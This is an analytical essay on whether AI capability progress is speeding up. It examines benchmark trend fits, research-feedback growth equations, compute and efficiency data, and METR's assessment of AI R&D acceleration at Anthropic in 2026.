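Saturated tests, on which models score near the maximum, add little information. On a logistic curve, a one-point error in a score shifts the estimate of a model's ability about five times as far at 95% as at 50%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, plots this loss of precision for individual benchmarks. The hardest new tests have the opposite problem, because nearly all models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of these tests.

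Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get on a test. If 10% of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. The formula assumes a perfect model would score 100%, so it underrates every model good enough to reach the actual maximum.

New results can also change old scores, because the method estimates all the scores together. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In Epoch AI's figures from September 2026, GPT-5.2 was ahead by a quarter of a point. Changes of this size hardly affect a four-year trend, but they matter when judging whether the latest model is ahead of that trend, because 2 points is about seven weeks of recent progress.

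Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on using a logistic curve to relate ability to test scores. Under this curve, improving from 90% to 99% on a test takes as much extra ability as improving from 50% to 92%. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, under which the first improvement needs less than a quarter as much extra ability as the second. It fitted the scores equally well. The data therefore don't determine how far apart two abilities are, and the shape of a trend depends on which curve is used.

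The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues repeated their analysis 100 times, leaving out a random set of benchmarks each time, and the estimated rate of progress was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. They also found that models did better on benchmarks for which leading companies publish scores than on other benchmarks. The gap was equivalent to two or three months of progress, but chance could explain it.

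### Looking for a speed-up in simulated data

To test how quickly their method would detect an acceleration, Ho and colleagues simulated histories of AI progress with known trends. A typical simulation included hundreds of models released over ten years, each with scores on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. Ability rose at a constant rate until 2027, when the rate suddenly doubled.

They detected speed-ups by searching for a bend in the trend, and this search gave false alarms in 38% of simulations of steady progress. With moderate noise, it found the doubled pace within two or three months. Detection took about four times as long when the noise was raised from half to four times the normal level. It also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up, but the size of the speed-up made little difference.

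Detection was so quick because the change was sudden. Three months after the pace doubles, the best models are 0.14 units above the old trend, nearly three times the random scatter of 0.05 units in the paper's example. If the pace instead doubled gradually over two years, the best models would be less than 0.01 units above the old trend after three months and would take a year to reach 0.14 units. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that real accelerations may be more gradual and need other methods to detect. Their simulations don't test whether the detector can distinguish a single speed-up from superexponential growth.

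Orban (2025), in *Jolting Technologies*, set out to detect continuing acceleration directly. Orban calls for benchmark series of at least five years and names suitable tests, including the general knowledge test MMLU and the image recognition test ImageNet. But all the paper's results, including a case study of AI agents, come from simulated series. Orban says a test on real data must wait for suitable long-run records.

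On the simulated series, its detector had these rates of success and false alarm:

| Noise | Real jolts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 5% |
| Medium | 92% | 8% |
| High | 85% | 15% |

These figures don't measure how often real AI progress follows the pattern. If only one series in ten followed it, more than 60% of the detector's alarms at high noise would be false.

The paper also looks for what Orban calls a "jolt", which is a weaker condition than superexponential growth. If C(t) is a measure of ability, a jolt occurs when its third derivative, C‴, is positive, meaning that the acceleration of C is increasing. Ordinary exponential growth meets this condition at all times, and so does t³, whose doubling time gets longer. Orban acknowledges that a positive C‴ isn't enough to make doubling times shrink.

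A ratio that the paper defines, but doesn't use as its test, would work better:

J = (C‴ × C) / (C′ × C″)

This ratio equals 1 for an exponential and is above 1 for the hyperbola and the curve whose logarithm is quadratic. For a hyperbola in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it is about 1.3. But any estimate of the ratio would rely on noisy scores, and small errors in those scores become much larger in C‴.

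### The April 2024 break

When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores, it dated the change in the rate of progress to April 2024. The rate rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 16 ECI points a year. The new rate was 1.95 times the old one, just below the factor of two they required to report an acceleration. Including models from before 2023 reduced the ratio to about 1.7.

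Epoch AI repeated the search on the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Only 17 had the highest score to date when they came out. The analysts tried 5,000 possible dates for a bend and chose 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared error. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The annual rate therefore increased by about 85%, though the page's summary gives 90%.

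The size and date of the speed-up are quite uncertain. When the analysts repeatedly resampled the data, the middle 90% of results put the later rate between 1.3 and 3.1 times the earlier one, and the start of the speed-up between March 2023 and August 2024.

The slower period also rests on only six record-setting models, whose scores rose unevenly. The best score rose by about 22 points in the 15 months between DeepMind's Gopher and GPT-4, then by 1.5 points in the next 13 months. The early part of the record could therefore show a temporary pause rather than years of slow growth. But the interval for Gopher's score runs from 82 to 110, so the apparent rapid rise before GPT-4 may be an error.

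The analysts compared the bend only with a single straight line and left smooth curves for later work. A quadratic can also be fitted to their published scores. In the table, AIC and BIC measure how well each curve fits, with a penalty for adjustable parameters, and lower values are better. The quadratic's figures and all three forecasts are new calculations.

| Curve | AIC | BIC | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
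|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 48.8 | 50.4 | 156.9 |
| Quadratic | 46.1 | 48.6 | 163.4 |
| Two lines joined in April 2024 | 43.6 | 47.0 | 162.9 |

The line with a bend fits best, but only slightly better than the quadratic. AIC favours it by about three to one, which overstates its advantage because the penalty doesn't fully account for searching thousands of possible dates for the bend. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, scored 162.5. This is strong evidence against the single line but doesn't help choose between the other two curves, which were still half a point apart at that date. They won't differ by three points, roughly the error on a recent score, until about March 2027.

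A later report, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight curves, including a quadratic and a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the early part of a record and measured how well the curve predicted later models' results, mainly over the next six months. The four records were the ECI, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index from WeirdML, a programming test.

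Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions on the first three records. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Their arrival is a plausible cause of the speed-up, although companies also expanded reinforcement learning and let models do more computation per answer at about the same time. Several curves that keep getting steeper also predicted well, so the analysts could not settle on one growth rate.

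WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on those conditions. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up. The other three records mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. The speed-up may therefore be much smaller in other kinds of work.

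This overlap also makes the agreement between the ECI and METR's horizons less convincing. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the 2024 acceleration in both records could come from a shared measurement error. Researchers choose benchmarks with current models in mind, so the tests and the models don't develop independently.

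### A steady rate since September 2024

Epoch AI has since updated the comparison with data from 1 September 2026. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The new rate is slightly lower than the earlier 15.5 because reasoning models began about 5 points above the older trend, and the earlier analysis included that jump in the slope of its second line. The difference therefore doesn't indicate a slowdown.

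Ho and colleagues found that METR's time horizons rise roughly exponentially with the ability score. By their formula, the horizon doubles with every 4.5 or so ECI points, so at 14 points a year it doubles in just under four months. That is close to METR's recent figures, though the formula comes from METR's data.

If progress kept speeding up, the ECI's recent scores should curve upward. The 13 record-setting reasoning models lie close to a straight line, so a single speed-up followed by a steady rate is enough to describe the public record. But 13 models over 21 months are too few to rule out a lot of curvature. In a quadratic fitted to them, the yearly rate rises by 2.6 points each year, with a standard error of 2.5. The 95% range includes both a slight slowdown and a rise from 7 to 21 points a year.

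In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* asked whether Claude Mythos Preview had broken the trend. Outside analysts estimated that the model would score about 161 on the ECI, roughly on trend. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index, it seemed to make about six months of progress in two months. The two results are not independent, because the analysts converted Anthropic's scores to get their estimate.

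Todd concluded that it was too early to tell. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up after a period behind the trend, or an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. He suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI.

The next two models to set a record on the ECI were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. They scored 2.3 and 1.4 points above a trend line fitted only to the reasoning models released by March, which put them about nine and five weeks ahead of the trend. The trend line reached Claude Fable 5's score by mid-July, and no public model in the September data had beaten that score.

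## Records of computing power and research effort

The ECI and METR's time horizons have both risen faster since about 2024, but neither record shows whether the cause was more chips, more researchers or AI systems improving AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, multiply training compute, T, by algorithmic efficiency, A, and assume that doubling either one has the same effect on ability. From Epoch AI's data they estimate this relationship, where ln is the natural logarithm:

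change in ECI = 6.5 × change in ln(A × T)

The index therefore gains about 4.5 points each time A × T doubles. The ECI's pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024, which required the yearly growth factor of A × T to triple. Companies might have gone from multiplying training compute by 4 each year to multiplying it by 12, while algorithms improved at a steady pace. Or algorithmic efficiency might have gone from tripling each year to growing ninefold, because companies hired more researchers or because AI had begun to help researchers. Each of these histories would produce the same scores, and a gradual rise in the growth rate of spending could produce a smooth upward curve.

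### The growth equation

Economists often describe research with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. For AI software it becomes

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^−β

R is the research input and k is a constant. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the growth rate. λ is below 1 if researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The number β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, doubling efficiency halves the growth rate from the same research input.

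Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When efficiency doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β). If λ/β is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency improves, so growth is superexponential. If λ/β is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls.

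Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one example, and one and a half times as many in the other. The table extends both examples to a fourth doubling.

| AI researchers | Papers needed (3 times as many each time) | Months taken | Papers needed (1.5 times as many each time) | Months taken |
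|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

With λ at 1, each doubling needs 2^β times as much work as the last. That is about 3 times as much in the slowing case, where λ/β is 0.63, and about 1.5 times as much in the accelerating case, where λ/β is 1.7. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the accelerating case the number of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty, and all the remaining doublings would fit into the first eight months.

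Slowing growth could still be very fast. In another of Forethought's examples, the ratio is 0.7 and efficiency doubles in one month when AI first takes over all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. A capability chart would show a sharp speed-up when automation arrived, followed by a gradual slowdown. A jump in the pace of progress after automation is therefore not evidence that the ratio is above 1.

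A ratio not far above 1 can produce the growth that forecasters describe. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, the ratio is about 1.2. This assumes that λ is 1 and that the time horizon doubles whenever efficiency does. Distinguishing such growth from an exponential would require estimating the ratio with an error well below 20%.

The equation also assumes that every improvement reaches the AI researchers immediately. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the generation time, the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes, rapidly approaches zero. If a company always needed three months to produce its next model, growth could still be superexponential but not hyperbolic.

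λ and β may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose two training processes each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Overall efficiency can then at most double, however fast that process improves. The trend could curve upward for a while and then flatten.

### Estimating the ratio from human research

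Nobody has data from fully automated AI research, but the ratio can be estimated from research by people. If efficiency has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case:

λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

The growth rates are logarithms, so if efficiency and effort both triple each year, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. If efficiency triples while effort doubles, the ratio is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

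The calculation needs a data series for efficiency and one for each research input: researchers, compute for experiments, and inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) used for research. It also needs each input's share of spending, because Cunningham and colleagues weight the inputs' growth rates by those shares. The formula assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. If that rate is rising, which is when the formula matters most, the resulting ratio is too low.

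Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software, with effort measured by the number of researchers in a field. The central estimate is 1.4 for computer vision, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. It is 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

After adding gains that these figures leave out, Forethought's best guess for AI software is about 1 to 4. It lowers this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had more and more compute for experiments, and some of the progress credited to them may have come from the extra chips. Forethought also argues that efficient algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth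 of its compute. The lowered range still includes both slowing and superexponential growth.

### Training compute

The training-compute record is the longest of the input series. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, or doubled every five or six months. One of its largest estimates is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 24 times its estimate for the first GPT-4, released 28 months earlier, or growth of just under fourfold a year.

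Public data on training compute became scarcer in 2024, just as AI capabilities began to improve faster. Chan and colleagues note that many leading companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute that year. Outside estimates for later models are uncertain, and no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026 could extend the series. Analysts therefore can't check whether faster growth in training compute explains the faster progress since 2024. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure, but it doesn't create a public series.

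The older figures don't explain the bend either. If compute grew four- to fivefold a year and efficiency tripled, the rule from Cunningham and colleagues predicts that the ECI would rise by 16 to 18 points a year. That is close to the recent pace but about twice the pace before April 2024, when both inputs were already growing at these rates. The estimate of 6.5 may be too high. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a simple comparison across models would credit compute with some of the gains from algorithms.

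### Algorithmic efficiency

Researchers usually can't measure algorithmic efficiency directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in models' ability the growth in training compute would explain, and attribute the rest to better algorithms and data. Their results vary widely. The table converts published estimates into values of λ/β, assuming that research effort triples every year. Pre-training is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

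| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Pre-training at frontier scale | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 to 10 times | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| Scores on many benchmarks | about 6 times (range 1 to 50) | 1.6 (0 to 3.6) |
| Catch-up progress | 16 to 60 times | 2.5 to 3.7 |

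Ho and colleagues made the benchmark estimate using the same combined scale as the ECI. Their estimate ranges from no progress to a fiftyfold gain per year.

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. A study of pre-training leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages, which have contributed much of the recent progress. Catch-up estimates measure how much less compute later developers need to match a level a leading model has already reached. Those developers can copy proven methods and train on the outputs of stronger models, so catch-up can be very fast even if the frontier advances more slowly.

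Efficiency gains also depend on scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore have depended on growing compute. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not have that growth, so the true ratio for them could be lower than the table suggests.

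Missing data on compute also cause errors for the newest models. If analysts underestimate a model's training compute by a factor of three, they overestimate its efficiency by the same factor. A threefold gain in one year could then look ninefold, and analysts could mistake faster growth in spending for faster research.

### Experiments, staff and research by AI

Training compute is also a poor measure of research effort. Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open family of models, give similar proportions. A company could greatly expand its experiments while the compute for its largest training run barely changed.

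No public data series tracks the computing power used for AI experiments. Cunningham and colleagues instead use the world's total stock of AI chips, which Epoch AI estimates is growing 3.3-fold a year. But companies also use those chips to serve customers, and growth in the total doesn't show how much computing power any one company gave its researchers.

Staff numbers are somewhat better. Epoch AI estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. But that count includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, and even this range leaves λ/β very uncertain. If efficiency triples each year and staff are the only research input, λ/β is 1.6 when staff double each year and 1 when they triple.

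Few records exist yet of research by AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend on inference for research. They quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that internal coding inference had grown 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but OpenAI didn't say what level it reached.

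That missing level affects the estimate of λ/β. If such inference averaged 5% of research spending during a period of growth this fast, total research effort would grow nearly fivefold a year instead of threefold. With efficiency still tripling each year, λ/β would fall from 1 to about 0.7.

Most other evidence comes from staff self-reports. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff put the gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. In a 2025 METR study, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

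### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues combine these figures to estimate whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. They multiply three quantities:

λ/β × research gain per ECI point × 6.5

Each stands for one step in the feedback loop. Research effort improves efficiency, efficiency improves the models, and better models add to research effort. If their product is above 1, the loop sustains its own acceleration.

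They take λ/β to be 1 because both efficiency and research effort have roughly tripled each year. The product then exceeds 1 if each ECI point adds at least 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9%. It assumes that AI gave no clear benefit when Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, and a fourfold benefit 16 ECI points later:

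ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

The product is then about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be strengthening.

The conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, λ/β rises to 1.6 and the threshold drops from 15% to about 9%, almost exactly the estimated gain. If it grows tenfold, the threshold is 7% and the condition is already met. If the 6.5 should instead be about 3, which would fit the ECI's slower growth before April 2024, the threshold rises to around 30%.

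The 9% is also weak evidence about the present. It is calculated from a self-reported fourfold benefit, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. That benefit is for Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. A lower benefit would weaken the case for self-sustaining acceleration. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent rate could be higher. If AI made staff only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points and 4 times as productive after all 16, the gain over the second half was about 15% per point, right at the threshold.

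In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. They are least certain about how better models affect the rate of algorithmic progress.

The calculation also leaves out the revenue and investment that better models bring in, which pay for more chips and staff. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. An upward curve could therefore come partly from revenue and investment funding further AI expansion, which data on algorithms alone would not capture.

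### What companies could record

Cunningham and colleagues ask companies how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among inputs, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies could also test directly how far compute can replace researchers, by giving teams random amounts of each. Since this would be expensive, the paper suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

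Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using them together because none tracks automation perfectly. The table gives explanations other than automation for changes in five of them.

| Record | Possible sign of automation | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of researchers | Falls | Less funding or a change of strategy |
| Compute for internal AI use | Grows faster than compute for customers | Market demand or pressure from investors |
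| Compute's share of research spending | Rises | Larger training runs or changes in chip prices |
| Researchers' working time | Shifts from coding to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Falls faster | Better data or gains that appear only at larger scale |

One recommendation is that companies begin by recording headcount, the distribution of compute and compute's share of spending. Software that tracks researchers' time would take more work to set up. Regular staff surveys also take little work, though people may misjudge their own productivity or stop reporting gains on tasks they no longer do.

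Even headcount figures can be hard to interpret. AI can make human researchers more valuable until it can replace them completely, so a company might hire more people as automation advances. Chan and colleagues also warn that AI could do most research tasks while one human task, such as setting the overall direction, still limits progress. Automating that task could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the metrics.

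## Company data on unreleased models

AI companies already keep several of these records, and METR examined many of them at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's records include test scores for unreleased models, so they are more up to date than any public index. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. This is strong evidence of a speed-up, but growth is superexponential only if the pace keeps rising.

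### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it saw. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) The data included:

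- benchmark and AECI scores for internal models, and how much AI agents spent on the test tasks
- past figures for algorithmic efficiency, and for the strength of models after pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- spending on AI agents over time
- lines of code, staff surveys and documents on research that AI had done by itself

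METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

The main published result is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler description of the result, that benchmark progress over the past year matched that of October 2023 to October 2025.

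Most of the METR staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. This range is wider than the earlier interval because it describes what the models can do, not just their scores on one index.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain the higher scores. The estimate of 1.9 is about five standard errors above 1 on a log scale, judging by the lower half of the interval. Choosing the break date after seeing the data makes a speed-up look more certain than it is, but a margin this large would probably pass a stricter test.

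However, Anthropic estimated the older pace from only eight models. In spring 2026, it fitted a straight line to the scores of its frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and found a gain of 13.6 AECI points a year. With so few models, one or two unusual scores can noticeably change the old slope, and therefore the ratio.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could delete any non-public information from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR could disclose any deletions and whether its findings depended on the deleted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can examine the AECI result but not most of the evidence about what caused it.

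METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the deleted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the deletions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace.

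### What the unreleased models add

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists the recent unreleased models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August to September, and Model 4 in September to October. The data also include an unreleased model from 2022. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in the system card, or accompanying technical document, for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

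The unreleased models matter more than this small change suggests. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's figures from the spring were consistent with this. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line through the earlier models, or about five months ahead. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model released soon afterwards, was only one point above the line.

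A single jump and a faster pace would produce similar scores in April 2026 but different ones in October. The table shows how far above the old trend line Anthropic's best model would be in each case, assuming the old pace was 13.6 points a year.

| | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 5.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 1.9 times the old pace since October 2025 | 6.1 points | 12.2 points |

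The error on a recent ECI score is about three points. If AECI scores are about as accurate, nobody could have told the two cases apart in April, but by October the gap was about twice the error.

Adding unreleased models can also exaggerate a speed-up. Suppose a company usually releases models three months after training ends. If a chart dates the older models by release and the newest ones by the end of training, its last twelve months contain fifteen months of development. Steady progress would then appear to speed up by a factor of 1.25. This effect alone can't explain a ratio of 1.9, but correcting for it would lower the ratio to about 1.5. The fairest comparison would date every model by the end of training and include unreleased models from earlier years.

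### Whether the pace is still rising

The AECI result compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace since, so it can't show whether the pace kept rising during the year. In the table, one hypothetical company jumps immediately from 13.6 points a year to 1.9 times that pace. The other speeds up smoothly, from the same old pace in October 2025 to 2.8 times that pace a year later.

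| Months since October 2025 | Points gained after a single speed-up | Points gained with a steadily rising pace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12.9 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| 24 | 51.7 | 76.2 |

Over the first year, both companies gain the same number of points and are never more than about three points apart. In the following year, the second company gains nearly twice as much as the first.

A year of data would often be too little to distinguish these two companies. If eight models appeared during the year and a typical score was off by 1.5 points, a test for curvature would detect the rising pace only about 40% of the time.

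The rise in the published estimates may not mean that the pace is still increasing. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR published an estimate of 1.9. The earlier figure was a minimum, so the true speed-up could already have been 1.9 at that point.

A single speed-up can also produce rising estimates if it happened later than the assumed break. Suppose Anthropic kept its old pace for four months after October 2025 and then improved 2.3 times as fast. An analyst who averaged over the whole period since October would get a ratio of 1.7 after nine months and 1.9 after twelve.

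METR does report some evidence of continuing acceleration. In its list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR gives three reasons why it may have underestimated the speed-up:

- some growth rates seem to have risen further recently
- more automation of research tasks could speed up progress again
- the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world

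Recent rises in growth rates are the evidence most relevant to the superexponential claim. But METR presents them as a reason its estimate might be too low, not as a measured upward curve. A few months of faster growth could also easily be chance.

METR also gives three reasons why it may have overestimated the speed-up. Part of Anthropic's progress may come from causes other than AI, the AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. The speed-up is the new pace divided by the old one, so if Anthropic's normal pace was 20% higher than its pace in those years, the ratio falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

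Naam agrees in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that Anthropic's public models have improved faster, but attributes much of this to the company catching up with its rivals. The industry-wide record of the best model can also become steeper this way. If a company whose models improve quickly overtakes a leader whose models improve more slowly, the record steepens even if neither company has changed its pace.

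Combined revenue can appear to grow superexponentially even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total.

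In an invented example, one company starts with revenue of 20 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, then 4.3-fold, 5.4-fold and 7-fold. It can never grow more than tenfold a year, so the apparent acceleration eventually stops.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae, METR estimates, with a great deal of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up. With a ratio of 1.9, this means that even without AI's help, Anthropic would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

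Even if training compute is ruled out, other inputs could explain the acceleration, such as staff and computing power for experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. Their analysis does not establish how much came from AI. METR saw detailed records of these inputs, but Anthropic removed its reasons for attributing most of the present speed-up to AI.

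Anthropic had given a lower estimate in its August risk report. The company said research was significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). KSL reports that METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

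In a companion to its main assessment, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

#### Staff surveys

In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. They had estimated about sixfold for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, and about fourfold for Mythos Preview before that. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the productivity multiplier from AI tripled in roughly half a year.

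METR considers the polls very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort and because a gain for one person does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and for the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to estimate such gains accurately.

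Time saved is hard to measure partly because AI changes which tasks people do. An engineer might ask a model for fifty charts that would have taken a week to make by hand. If the engineer would never have spent a week on them, counting the whole week as time saved greatly overstates the benefit.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a true fourfold gain as one that leaves Anthropic as well off as if every technical employee could work four hours for each hour that passed, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post describes such a gain as very unlikely. A true twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe.

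#### Code

Counts of code don't rely on self-reports, but they measure output rather than discoveries. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The company also says Claude can match skilled people at running well-specified experiments but is much weaker at choosing goals.

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to convert the eightfold figure into a gain in researchers' output. The gain depends on how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If researchers spend half their time coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of planning and interpretation, then even instant coding can only double their output. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that AI had also sped up the other half, or that researchers now write more code for each result. Kwa notes that some of his colleagues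 disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that his mathematics had been checked by Claude but not by another person.

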